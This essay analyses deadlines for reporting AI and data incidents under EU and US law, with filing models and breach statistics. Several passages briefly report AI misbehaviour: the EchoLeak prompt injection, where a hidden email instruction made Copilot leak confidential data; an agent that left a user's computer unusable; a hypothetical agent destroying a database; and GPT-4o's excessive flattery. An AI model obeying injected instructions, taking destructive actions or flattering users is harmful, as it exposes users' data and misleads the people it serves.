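# Reporting deadlines for AI incidents whose causes are not yet known

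## What a reporting deadline measures, and why causes come late

An incident reporting rule requires an organisation to tell a public authority when something has gone wrong, so that the authority can limit the damage and other organisations can avoid repeating it. Banks, airlines, hospitals and nuclear plants have worked under such rules for decades, but rules for artificial intelligence (AI) are newer. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that the EU AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents" and that California's SB 53 concerns "critical safety incidents" involving frontier models. The duty to report may fall on the provider, which develops or supplies the AI system, or on the deployer, which uses it.

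Whether an event counts as an AI incident depends on what caused it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses the definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which describes an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm may be injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. Somebody has to connect the harm to the system, which can take much longer than the hours or days that a law allows for the first report.

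### The stretch that a deadline covers

The time between an incident and someone in the responsible organisation noticing it is the detection lag. The moment of awareness comes later, when the organisation counts in law as knowing of the incident, and the reporting deadline usually runs from then. The organisation then files a report, which an official eventually reads. Attribution, which means establishing what caused the incident and whether an AI system had a part in it, can happen before awareness, months after the first report or not at all.

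A deadline limits only the time from its trigger (the fact, suspicion or judgment that starts the clock) to the report. In an invented case, an AI system starts leaking customer records on day 0 and the deployer notices on day 40. Its lawyers conclude on day 45 that the law applies, which starts a three-day deadline. The deployer reports on day 48, and an official opens the report on day 55. The official would open it on day 53 if the deadline were one day, or on day 35 if better monitoring halved the time to detection.

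The US deadline for banks to report suspicious transactions excludes the time a bank spends reviewing an account before it concludes that it has reason to suspect, which may be long. A bank must file a suspicious activity report when it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that a transaction of at least $5,000 involves illegal funds, evades the law or has no apparent lawful purpose. Under the regulation, *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* in the US government's online eCFR, the report is due within 30 calendar days of "initial detection" of facts that may justify it. A bank that has identified no suspect gets 30 more days, with an absolute limit of 60. *Date of “Initial Detection” and the 30-Day SAR Clock*, from the trade site BankersOnline, explains that the period starts when the bank reaches that conclusion, rather than when its monitoring software first raises an alert.

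A filing deadline also does not ensure that anyone reads the report. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that law enforcement agencies used the Treasury's portal to access about 5.4% of the currency transaction reports filed there from 2014 through 2023. Banks file those reports under a fixed rule for cash transactions above $10,000, so the figure cannot be generalized to suspicious activity reports, which require judgment.

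### Triggers, tiers and stages

Lawmakers can start the clock at five different points.

| Trigger | The clock starts when | Effect on the report |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | the event happens | The deadline can pass before anyone notices the event |
| Discovery | someone in the organisation notices the event | The report comes early and contains little about cause or scale |
| Suspicion | the organisation has reason to think the event may be reportable | False alarms arrive along with real cases |
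| Established cause | an investigation ties the event to a cause | The report is informative, but no deadline binds the investigation |
| Judgment of importance | the organisation decides that the event is serious enough | The organisation influences when its own clock starts |

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, compares two triggers for reporting cyber incidents in its *Recommendations to Achieve Greater Convergence in Cyber Incident Reporting* (2023). One is detection of the incident, and the other is materiality, a judgment of its importance. With a detection trigger, the authority has to balance its wish for early news against the time a bank needs to understand what happened. With a materiality trigger, banks struggle to measure severity in the first hours. Several authorities have therefore told banks orally to report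 incidents that have not crossed the materiality threshold but might, which in effect makes suspicion the trigger again.

Some older laws that require reports based on suspicion also cover incidents involving AI. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority instructs reporting bodies to file a report when the use of generative AI or deepfakes gives rise to suspicion, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). Because the instruction names AI, officials can later separate these reports from the rest.

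Reporting rules also set a threshold, the severity or probability above which an organisation must report. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* says that badly chosen triggers and thresholds produce "systematic blind spots". It found no earlier work that tested escalation criteria for AI incidents on real cases.

Tiered deadlines require organisations to report more severe incidents sooner. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes a range from 24 hours for the most severe incidents to 15 days for the most benign. Staged reporting varies how much the organisation must report at each stage. The organisation files a short initial report, which may be incomplete, then follow-ups and a final report on the same incident. A law can use both. One difficulty with tiering is that an organisation must judge how severe an incident is before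 it knows how long it has to report it.

Staged reporting works better when causes are slow to identify. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the European Commission's template, under which the initial report covers what went wrong and the likely cause, and the final report gives the definitive root cause. The paper treats how much causal information an initial report should seek as an open question. The US bank rule is cruder, giving banks 30 extra days to identify a suspect and then requiring the report whether or not they have done so. If a laundering scheme is ongoing, the bank must also telephone law enforcement immediately.

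### Why the causes of AI incidents take long to establish

The FSB observes that the root cause of a cyber incident may stay unknown for some time, and AI systems add difficulties of their own. AI agents, for example, are systems that carry out tasks by using tools such as browsers and code. Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent incidents into system factors (training data, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions, the code around the model), contextual factors (the task, the tools, the information the agent encountered) and cognitive errors (observable failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly). One incident can involve all three kinds of cause.

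In 2025, researchers found a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot called EchoLeak. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but outsiders can't tell from public information whether Copilot failed to recognise the instructions as hostile or recognised them and complied anyway. These two failures require different fixes.

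A language model's outputs also vary because it usually generates text partly at random, so the same request can produce a harmless answer today and a harmful one tomorrow. To reproduce a fault, an investigator needs the exact model version and settings and everything the model had in its input. Otherwise, the investigator must rerun the task in the hope that the fault recurs. If a fault appears once in 200 runs, it takes about 600 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

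Records may be deleted before an investigation begins if the incident is detected after the retention period ends. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements to store nothing by default.

The surviving evidence may be spread across several parties. The provider knows how it changed the model between versions. The deployer may hold the prompts and the surrounding code, a tool's supplier knows what state the tool was in, and the user knows which permissions the agent had. A first report from any one of them therefore covers only part of the evidence.

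An incident can also involve both human and model error. A user may give an ambiguous instruction, such as asking for "a concise summary" rather than "a three-sentence summary", or may give an agent far more access than its task needs. One agent with access to a user's machine made changes that left the computer unusable. Whether to blame the agent or the access depends partly on what one hopes to fix. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began raising an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations because of an edit to its standing instructions. A model's written reasoning sometimes helps to distinguish human error from model error, though it does not always match the process that produced the action.

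Even with full access to its own system, a developer may still have to guess at the cause of an incident. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Although OpenAI had the best view of the evidence, it afterwards offered only a hypothesis, that changes which had each looked beneficial "may have played a part" in combination.

Other harms show only in aggregate. Suppose an update raises the rate at which a model wrongly refuses benefit claims from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. A deployer with 500 claims a month would expect one wrongful refusal every month instead of one every two months, and could not tell the change from chance. A provider that pooled the results of 100 such deployers would expect 100 a month instead of 50, an increase far too large to be chance. But the provider would need to know which refusals were wrongful, and the deployers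 are often the ones who have that information.

### When an organisation decides to file

An organisation that has noticed an event, and does not yet know its cause, has to decide whether to report under uncertainty. If it cares only about cost, it files when

p × q × F > c

where p is the chance that the event is reportable, q the chance that the authority catches an organisation that stayed silent, F the penalty for silence and c the cost of filing. Dividing by q × F gives the threshold: file when p exceeds c / (q × F).

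Suppose organisations notice 1,000 events. For 900 of them p is 0.02, and for the other 100 it is 0.5, so 18 + 50 = 68 events are reportable. If q is 0.2, F is $1 million and c is $20,000, the threshold is $20,000 / $200,000 = 0.10. Organisations therefore file on the 100 events where p is 0.5 and not on the other 900. The authority receives 100 reports, 50 of which concern reportable events.

If the deadline is earlier, before anyone can tell the two groups apart, every event has the same p, 68 / 1,000 = 0.068. That is below the threshold of 0.10, so nobody files. This is under-reporting, the failure to file reports that the rule was meant to obtain, and the early deadline causes it even when everyone acts in good faith. A legislator might respond by raising F to $10 million. The threshold then drops to 0.01, and organisations file on all 1,000 events, whether or not they can tell the groups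 apart. The authority receives all 68 real cases mixed in with 932 others, which is over-reporting.

A cheap initial report eases the dilemma. If the $20,000 cost is split into $5,000 for a short notice and $15,000 for a full follow-up, and F is again $1 million, the threshold for the notice is 0.025, so organisations send one for all 1,000 events by the early deadline. The threshold for the follow-up is 0.075. Once organisations can tell the groups apart, they complete 100 reports and retract the other 900, formally withdrawing them because the events proved not to be reportable. If retraction is free, the total cost is $6.5 million, compared with $20 million when a large penalty forces organisations to file full reports on all the events.

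| Scheme | Reports | Real cases among them | Real cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| F = $1m, groups distinguishable | 100 | 50 | 18 |
| F = $1m, deadline too early to distinguish them | 0 | 0 | 68 |
| F = $10m | 1,000 | 68 | 0 |
| F = $1m, notice then follow-up | 1,000 notices, then 100 full reports | 68, then 50 | 0, then 18 |

The authority still has to handle 1,000 notices at the start, and it loses 18 real cases to retractions. The scheme would also fail if a notice cost more than $13,600, because notices would again go unsent.

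Filing often takes the most work when p is least certain. The FSB describes a large bank with operations in Europe and the United States that, in the first 72 hours of a cyber incident, has to telephone at least five authorities, write 7 to 13 reports, complete 12 to 14 initial forms and enter details in 5 to 9 online portals. Its incident responders check each text while trying to contain the incident. On the other side of the inequality, q can be low for reasons that fines cannot fix. For example, an inspector who finds an unreported event may be unable to tell whether the organisation hid it or never noticed.

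Penalties can also raise c, if reporting an incident exposes the organisation to punishment for it. When a bank files a report, US law protects it from liability for the disclosure. India's AI guidelines go further and separate the national incident database from any threat of penalty. Of the twenty jurisdictions in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, India is the only one that treats the absence of a consequence as a design choice. Removing the threat of penalty lowers c, but if there is also no penalty for failing to report, F is zero, and the database depends on organisations that have their own reasons to report.

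### Crying wolf

*A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Előd Takáts, 2006) models over-reporting by banks. A transaction is money laundering with probability α, below one half. A bank that pays a monitoring cost m receives a high or low signal, which is correct with probability δ, above one half. It can then file a report at cost c. The government sees whether the bank filed a report but never sees the signal. It decides how hard to investigate, and it fines the bank F if it prosecutes laundering that the bank didn't report, but it doesn't fine needless reports.

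By Bayes' rule the probability of laundering is

- after a low signal, β₀ = α(1 − δ) / (α + δ − 2αδ)
- after a high signal, β₁ = αδ / (1 − α − δ + 2αδ)

With the illustrative values α = 0.1 and δ = 0.8, β₀ is about 0.03 and β₁ about 0.31. A report from a bank that files only on high signals therefore raises the government's suspicion from 0.1 to about 0.31, while a report from a bank that files on everything leaves it at 0.1.

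The bank starts filing on low signals once β₀ × I₀ × F exceeds c, where F is the fine and I₀ is the chance that the government uncovers the truth about an unreported transaction. This is the same filing rule as before, with β₀ as p and I₀ as q. If fines are very low, the bank neither monitors nor reports. With mid-range fines, it monitors and files selectively. When fines exceed c / (β₀ × I₀), it files on everything, and the rate of prosecution falls back to what it would be with no reports. Society is then worse off than without fines, because it still pays for the monitoring and the paperwork.

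The middle range of fines exists only if filing is expensive enough relative to monitoring. Otherwise, any fine large enough to make the bank monitor also makes it report whatever it sees. Takáts therefore recommends lower fines and a fee for each report. He also concludes that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the government will investigate harder and the bank will already be under more pressure. FinCEN (2026), the US Treasury's financial crime agency, has proposed a milder change that would let banks concentrate their anti-money-laundering resources on higher-risk areas.

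His evidence for the model is suggestive at best. FinCEN's fines for failing to file reports rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Reports from deposit-taking institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004, while money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. A few annual totals cannot separate the effect of crying wolf from the effects of other changes in US law enforcement after September 2001.

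Better data come from Italy. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) followed 736 banks through 2012 and 2013, when supervisors inspected 325 of them. It compared inspected banks with similar uninspected ones, before and after the inspections, and estimated that an inspection raised the number of reports by about 18%. The effect came mainly from inspections that led to a reprimand or a sanction. The share of reports that Italy's financial intelligence unit rated as high-risk did not change significantly, so valuable reports increased along with poor ones. This is good evidence that pressure on banks need not dilute their reports. It is still consistent with the model, which predicts dilution only above a certain level of pressure, because Italian banks may have been below that level.

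The earlier period looks worse. In 2009 Italy replaced fixed criteria with banks' own assessments of risk, and dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, infer that banks then demanded less evidence before filing. Dismissed reports amounted to 7.5% of those the intelligence unit analysed in 2008, 20.7% in 2009, 13.1% in 2010 and 4.0% in 2011. Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues interpret the rise as crying wolf and credit the fall to a new computer system at the unit. They may be right, but they built their measure of the banks' standard of evidence from counts of reports, so it is a weak independent check. The backlog is more relevant to deadlines. In 2011, reports that the unit had received but not analysed reached 37% of the year's intake from financial firms, so a report filed on time could still wait in a queue.

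Charging a fee for reports conflicts with making the initial notice easy to file, since the fee is meant to discourage early filing and the easy notice to encourage it. The conflict arises because the model assumes that the bank sends a single message and can never revise it. If organisations can follow up on a report or retract it, the authority eventually learns which reports they still believe. With a short deadline, heavy fines and no second stage, the authority receives a flood of reports and never learns this.

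## Data breaches in Europe: 72 hours to notify

Since May 2018, Article 33 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required organisations to notify a data protection authority of a personal data breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, "where feasible". The duty falls on the controller, which decides why and how to use the data. A processor, such as a cloud company, handles data for the controller and must tell the controller about any breach. When a shop uses a hosted AI model to answer its customers, the shop is usually the controller and the model's provider is its processor.

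### The threshold for notifying

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, explains the rule in *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023). A breach is a failure of security, with or without an attacker, that leads to the loss, destruction, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data. A hospital that loses access to patient records, even briefly, must report the breach because it may have to cancel operations, which puts patients at risk. A media company that can't send its newsletter for a few hours after a power cut normally wouldn't have to notify anyone.

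The controller must notify unless the breach is "unlikely to result in a risk" to people's rights and freedoms. A controller that cannot judge the risk must therefore report the breach. If a high risk is likely, the controller must also inform the people affected without undue delay. The higher threshold for informing individuals is meant to spare them "notification fatigue".

A company's assessment of a breach can change long after the breach happens. A company that loses an encrypted laptop need not notify if the key is safe and it has another copy of the data. If it later learns that someone has obtained the key, or that the encryption was weak, it may have to notify.

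Failing to notify is much riskier for the controller than raising a false alarm. The authority can fine a controller up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover for failing to notify, and can impose a separate sanction if the failure reveals poor security. A needless notification carries no penalty. In the EDPB's example, a company reports a lost USB key, finds it misfiled in its own offices and asks the authority to amend the notification. In the filing rule p × q × F > c, F is large and c is only the work of filling in a form, so one would expect controllers to report many events with a low p.

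### When a controller becomes aware

The 72 hours start when the controller becomes aware of the breach, but the regulation doesn't define "aware". The EDPB considers a controller aware once it has a "reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data. That is more than a suspicion, but the controller doesn't need to know the cause or even the full effect. When an employee loses an unencrypted USB key, the company may never learn whether a stranger read the files, but it knows it has lost them, so it becomes aware when it notices the key is missing.

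After a first alert, the controller may carry out "a short period of investigation" to establish whether a breach occurred, and the 72 hours don't run during that period. The Board expects the controller to start investigating at once and, in most cases, to finish soon after the alert. In *Comments on Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR*, Tavares told the Board that "aware" was a bit vague and asked whether a controller must produce evidence of when it became aware. In the final guidelines, the Board still sets no fixed time limit on the investigation, but it warns that a controller that fails to act on an alert may have failed to notify.

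The controller has to assess the risk separately, after the 72-hour period has started. In *5 key takeaways from the EDPB's final guidelines*, the law firm Wyrick Robbins advises clients that they probably can't get more time by waiting for a full risk assessment, because the Board's guidance on sample breaches says that notification need not wait for one.

This division would work fairly well for an AI system that leaks data. Suppose a shop's chatbot shows one customer another customer's invoice. The shop is aware of the breach as soon as it has checked that the invoice is real, even if it doesn't yet know whether the fault lies in the model, a search tool or its own code. The check matters because language models can invent plausible names and addresses. Checking might take an hour with access to the customer database and much longer without it.

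### When the processor knows first

A processor must tell the controller of a breach "without undue delay", but the GDPR sets no limit in hours. The processor only has to establish that a breach has occurred, not assess its risk, before telling the controller. The EDPB considers the controller aware, in principle, once the processor has informed it, so if a cloud company takes ten days to tell its customers, their 72 hours start on the tenth day. The EDPB recommends that processors notify promptly and send details later, and suggests that their contracts with controllers require early notice. A processor must inform each affected customer.

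A controller can't always defend itself by saying that its processor didn't tell it about a breach, as Twitter found in the first large cross-border case under Article 33. A bug in its Android app, in code dating from November 2014, made some users' protected tweets public when they changed their email address. An outside researcher reported the bug on 26 December 2018, and lawyers at Twitter Inc. in San Francisco, the processor, decided on 3 January 2019 that it might be a data breach. Staff then forgot to bring in the data protection officer. Twitter's Dublin company, the controller, learned of the bug on 7 January and notified Ireland's Data Protection Commission the next day.

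The Commission ruled in December 2020 that the Dublin company should have known about the breach by 3 January, and fined it €450,000 for late notification and inadequate records. Counting 72 hours from that date, the notification was about two days late. The bug had existed for more than four years before anyone reported it.

### What can wait for a later report

Article 33 requires a notification to describe the nature of the breach, its likely consequences and the measures that the controller has taken or proposes, and to give a contact point. Where possible, the notification must also give the categories and approximate numbers of people and records affected. The cause isn't required, though the EDPB suggests that a controller may find it useful to name a processor whose failure caused the breach.

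A controller that lacks some of this information can supply it "in phases". The Board advises controllers to say in the first notification that more will follow, and to agree with the authority on how and when. Missing figures do not justify delay. A controller that misses the 72-hour deadline must still notify and give its reasons. For example, it might have kept finding further breaches while it investigated the first. It can then report them in one notification if they affected the same type of data in the same way within a short time. A chatbot fault that exposed data in hundreds of conversations could meet these conditions.

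Two later EU laws set fixed reporting stages instead of this loose phasing. NIS2, a directive on cybersecurity in sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital infrastructure, applies to "significant" incidents. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) applies to "major" incidents at banks, insurers and other financial firms.

| Report | Deadline | What it must contain | What can wait |
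|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR notification | 72 hours after awareness | Nature of the breach, contact point, likely consequences, measures | Exact numbers, any fact not yet known |
| NIS2 early warning | 24 hours after awareness | Whether the organisation suspects a malicious or unlawful act, and whether other countries may feel the effects | Severity, impact and cause |
| NIS2 notification | 72 hours after awareness | First assessment of severity and impact, with technical traces of an attack if available | Root cause |
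| NIS2 final report | One month after the notification | Detailed description, likely threat or root cause, remedies | The rest of an incident that is still going on, which needs a progress report instead |
| DORA initial notification | 4 hours after classification as major, and 24 hours after awareness | Times of detection and classification, description, the criteria that made the incident major, countries affected | Origin of the incident, if unknown |
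| DORA intermediate report | 72 hours after the initial notification | Current status, effects on clients and services, action taken | Final root cause and total cost |
| DORA final report | One month after the intermediate report | Root cause, date of resolution, costs and losses | Nothing, in principle |

The NIS2 early warning requires the least information of these documents. An organisation can complete it truthfully while knowing hardly anything about what happened, because the organisation has to state only whether it suspects malice and whether the incident could have effects abroad. Even the final NIS2 report needs to give only the threat or root cause "likely" to have triggered the incident, so it suits cases where the evidence never establishes the cause.

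DORA requires a bank to classify an incident before reporting it, by comparing the number of affected clients, hours of downtime, lost data, costs and other measures with set thresholds. The 24-hour limit is meant to keep the bank from taking too long over this, but a bank that concludes only on day three that an incident is major still has four hours from that conclusion to report it. The deadline then depends on the bank's own judgment, as it does for US listed companies, which must report a cyber incident within four business days of judging it material. A bank can also formally retract a report by using a DORA form to reclassify the incident as not major.

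One incident can trigger several of these deadlines. Suppose a bank learns at 9:00 on Monday that intruders have stolen customer data, and classifies the incident as major at 15:00. It must notify its financial supervisor by 19:00 the same day and the data protection authority by 9:00 on Thursday. If it notifies the supervisor at 19:00 on Monday, it must also send the supervisor an intermediate report by 19:00 on Thursday. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting* lists six overlapping EU regimes: the GDPR, NIS2, DORA and the laws on critical entities, electronic identification and the security of digital products.

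### Too many notifications, and too few

The law firm DLA Piper's *GDPR Fines and Data Breach Survey* of January 2026 found that European authorities had received an average of 443 breach notifications a day over the past year, or about 160,000 in total. The average a year earlier was 363 a day.

Figures from the United Kingdom, then still in the EU, suggest that regulators needed to act on only a minority of breach reports. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) reported in *GDPR: One year on* (2019) that it had received around 14,000 breach reports in the first year and closed more than 12,000. About 17.5% of the closed cases required further action from the organisation, and fewer than 0.5% led to an improvement plan or a fine. The other reports may still have been needed, since a controller may have dealt with a real risk before an official read the file.

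Calls to the ICO's telephone line are better evidence of over-reporting. In September 2018 its deputy commissioner, James Dipple-Johnstone, said that the line had been taking about 500 calls a week, and that roughly a third of the callers decided, after talking to an officer, that their breach didn't meet the threshold. He said some organisations were reporting to be transparent, to manage their own perceived risk or because they thought they had to report everything. A short conversation was evidently enough to screen out many of these cases, with less work for both sides than a written notification.

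There are also signs of under-reporting. In its January 2021 survey, DLA Piper counted 66,527 notifications since May 2018 in the Netherlands and 3,460 in Italy, which has more than three times as many people. Per head, the Dutch figure was over 60 times the Italian one. Companies in the two countries can't plausibly differ that much in how often they lose data. Habit explains part of the gap, since the EDPB notes that the Netherlands already required organisations to report breaches before the GDPR. Dutch organisations may also report trivial events, but a gap this large is hard to explain without a great deal of under-reporting in Italy.

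Authorities have fined organisations for reporting breaches late. Criminals tricked staff at hotels in the United Arab Emirates into revealing their Booking.com login details and obtained the data of more than 4,000 guests. The Dutch authority found that Booking.com learned of the breach on 13 January 2019 and reported it on 7 February, 22 days late. It fined the company €475,000. Such cases involve only organisations that eventually reported a breach or that someone else exposed, so they provide little evidence about breaches that nobody disclosed.

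### How much of the delay comes before the clock

Security firms call the time between an intrusion and its detection the dwell time. Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates intrusions, reported in *M-Trends 2025* that the median dwell time was 11 days in its 2024 cases, down from 416 days in 2011. The median was 10 days when the organisation found the intruder itself and 26 days when an outsider, such as the police or a security company, told it. When the attackers announced themselves, usually with a ransom demand, the median was 5 days. The spread of ransomware may therefore explain part of the decline since 2011.

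IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2024* gives a much longer figure, a mean of 194 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it. A few breaches that last for years can raise a mean substantially. IBM also surveyed companies that had suffered data breaches, while Mandiant examined intrusions it was hired to investigate. Neither sample represents all European controllers.

Even the shorter detection lag, 11 days, is much longer than the 72 hours allowed for notification. With that lag and no time spent on a preliminary investigation, a controller that uses its full 72 hours notifies 14 days after the breach. A 24-hour deadline would reduce this to 12 days, while halving the detection lag and keeping the 72 hours would reduce it to 8.5 days. With IBM's mean lag, notification comes after 197 days, or 195 with a 24-hour deadline.

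Apart from the 72-hour deadline, the GDPR also puts some pressure on controllers to detect breaches quickly. It requires them to have measures in place to establish immediately whether a breach has taken place, and the EDPB treats the ability to detect a breach in good time as an essential element of security. But an authority has to judge afterwards whether a controller's monitoring was good enough, which is much harder than checking whether a notification arrived within 72 hours.

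### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. (A separate omnibus amends the AI Act.) Its three main changes to breach reporting would give controllers 96 hours instead of 72, require them to notify the authority only if a breach was likely to result in a high risk, and have them report through a single EU portal. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* also lists a common reporting template among the changes. According to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus package*, the proposal would repeal the separate breach rules for telecommunications providers, so they would no longer have to report twice.

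The higher threshold for notification would probably matter more than the extra day, as the security company Bright Defense observes in *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* (2026). At present a controller must notify unless a risk is unlikely, so a controller in doubt has to report. Under the proposal it would have to notify only if a high risk was likely, so a controller in doubt could stay silent. If the extent of a breach emerges slowly, the first report might come weeks later or never.

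The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, nevertheless supported both the higher threshold and the longer deadline in a joint opinion of February 2026, as *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* records. Bright Defense reports that they expected the changes to reduce paperwork without weakening protection. The regulators who read the notifications want fewer of them, which counts in favour of the change. Controllers would still have to document every breach, so an authority could inspect the records later.

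One benefit of notification, according to the EDPB's own guidelines, is that the authority can advise a controller on whether to inform the people affected, and can order it to do so. But if both duties had the same threshold, a controller that wrongly decided the risk wasn't high would tell neither the authority nor the people affected, and nobody outside could correct the mistake.

The single portal has drawn more criticism. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would run it and forward each report to the right authorities. White & Case's *EU digital omnibus package* (2026) quotes a lawyer who expects the portal to have a limited effect because some parallel duties would remain outside it and companies could still face proceedings in several countries over the same facts. In *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), the industry association DIGITALEUROPE wants the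 portal to cover the AI Act too and complains that fragmented timelines force companies to file premature updates.

The association has a point about deadlines. The proposal leaves the triggers, contents and time limits of NIS2 unchanged, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, and Bright Defense says it also leaves DORA's reporting periods unchanged. An energy company with a significant incident would still have to give an early warning within 24 hours, even if it had 96 hours to report the personal data breach. The extra day would be most useful to organisations that only the GDPR covers.

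Governments disliked the portal for a different reason. *Omnibus VII (Digital omnibus)* (2026), a collection of member states' comments published by the Council of the EU, refers to a paper backed by the Netherlands, Italy, Germany, Spain, Sweden and France. The six countries called a single entry point inadequate because it wouldn't harmonise the underlying rules. They proposed harmonising the notification rules and creating an information point. Denmark says it has benefited greatly from its single national platform for these reports and wanted one for the EU, but it conceded in *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* that no other member state supported the idea.

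The Council, which represents the governments, has since moved away from much of the Commission's plan. In a May draft (Council of the EU, 2026), it kept the high-risk threshold but restored the 72-hour deadline and replaced the EU portal with national entry points. It also asked the EDPB for two public lists, one of circumstances where a high risk is likely and one where it is not. These would help with uncertain cases if the controller knows enough about the breach to find it on one of the lists.

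The Council announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The position keeps the national entry points, as White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, and adds an EU-level information point, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). It is less clear how long the deadline would be. The Spanish news site Diario Sabemos reports in *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) that the Council proposes to extend deadlines, which is hard to reconcile with the 72 hours in the May draft unless the extension applies to other deadlines.

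The Council and the European Parliament can begin negotiating only once the Parliament has its own position. In December 2026, the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that the Parliament had paused its internal talks because of a split in its largest group, the centre-right EPP. For now, controllers still have 72 hours to notify, and the lower threshold applies.

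## US listed companies: four business days from a judgment of materiality

Companies listed in the United States must promptly tell investors about certain important events by filing a Form 8-K with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In July 2023 the SEC added Item 1.05, "Material Cybersecurity Incidents", to the form. According to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Adopts Cybersecurity Disclosure Rules for Public Companies*, larger companies had to comply from 18 December 2023 and smaller ones from 15 June 2024. A company must file within four business days of deciding that an incident is material, whereas the GDPR's 72-hour deadline runs from awareness of a breach. The filing is public, so attackers can read it.

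### When the four days start

According to the law firm Tucker Ellis, a fact is legally material if there is a "substantial likelihood" that it would matter to a reasonable shareholder deciding whether to invest. When it adopted the rule, the SEC (2023) declined to add a dollar threshold because an incident can seriously harm a company's reputation or customers in ways that are hard to price.

A company that decides on Thursday 3 December 2026 that an incident is material must file by Wednesday 9 December, whether it discovered the incident that week or in October. The time between discovery and that decision is limited only by the requirement to decide "without unreasonable delay after discovery". The SEC first proposed "as soon as reasonably practicable", but changed the wording after companies objected that it would push them to reach conclusions with too little information.

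The SEC gives examples of unreasonable delay. A company may not delay the meeting of the board committee that decides on materiality past the time the committee normally needs to convene. It also may not extend its internal deadlines for rating an incident's severity, or change the criteria for telling management, in order to put off disclosure. Following normal procedures is enough to show good faith. The weakness of this standard is that a company with slow normal procedures can probably take longer to decide.

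A company can't wait for a complete investigation before deciding whether an incident is material. If intruders have reached what it considers its "crown jewels", such as data it could hardly operate without, it may know enough to call the incident material before it knows the full extent. Even so, the SEC expected that companies would usually need some time to decide, and that few filings would be due within a week of discovery.

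Item 1.05 covers only "unauthorized" occurrences on or through a company's information systems. An attack that used a flaw like EchoLeak to extract confidential data from an AI assistant would fit that definition. If an AI agent destroyed a database using permissions the company had given it, it is less clear whether anything "unauthorized" took place. If nothing did, the company might still have to tell investors under the general disclosure rules, but without the four-business-day deadline.

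### What the first filing contains

The company must describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and the material impact it has had, or is reasonably likely to have, on the company. Item 1.05 does not require the company to give the root cause. The company can also leave out technical details if disclosing them would hinder its response.

If the company doesn't yet know something that Item 1.05 requires, it must say so in the filing. It must then determine the missing information without unreasonable delay and amend the filing within four business days of doing so. The SEC first planned to collect updates in quarterly and annual reports, but decided that investors would find amendments sooner. A company need not publish every new finding, though it may have to correct a statement that turns out to have been false. Unlike DORA and NIS2, Item 1.05 sets no date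 for a final report, so if the investigation never establishes the incident's impact, the company never files one.

The US Attorney General can delay a filing by up to 30 days by notifying the SEC in writing that disclosure poses a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The Attorney General can extend the delay by up to 30 days on the same grounds and, in extraordinary circumstances, by up to 60 more for national security only, for a maximum of 120 days. Any longer delay requires an SEC order. KPMG's *SEC cybersecurity guidance* explains that a company can consult the Justice Department about a delay without conceding that the incident is material.

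### What companies filed

ComplianceHub.Wiki's *SEC Cybersecurity Rules* counts 54 companies that made 80 Form 8-K disclosures about cyber incidents between December 2023 and early 2025, with 26 under Item 1.05. European authorities now receive more than five times as many breach notifications in a single day. The GDPR covers far more organisations and much smaller breaches, so the gap does not measure under-reporting in the United States. But the materiality threshold does keep filings few enough for an investor to read them all.

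Many of the first companies to file under Item 1.05 didn't have to. Microsoft filed on 19 January 2024, a week after noticing that a state-backed group had been reading some employees' email since late November. It reported no material impact on its operations and had not determined whether the intrusion was likely to hurt its finances. Hewlett Packard Enterprise filed five days later, also reporting no material impact, about an intrusion it attributed to the same group. The intruders had been in its email since May 2023, and it had learned of them on 12 December, 43 days before it filed.

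Neither company had judged its incident material, so the four-day deadline never started. In both cases, the intruders had already been inside for much longer than the company then took to file, and a shorter filing deadline could not have removed that earlier delay.

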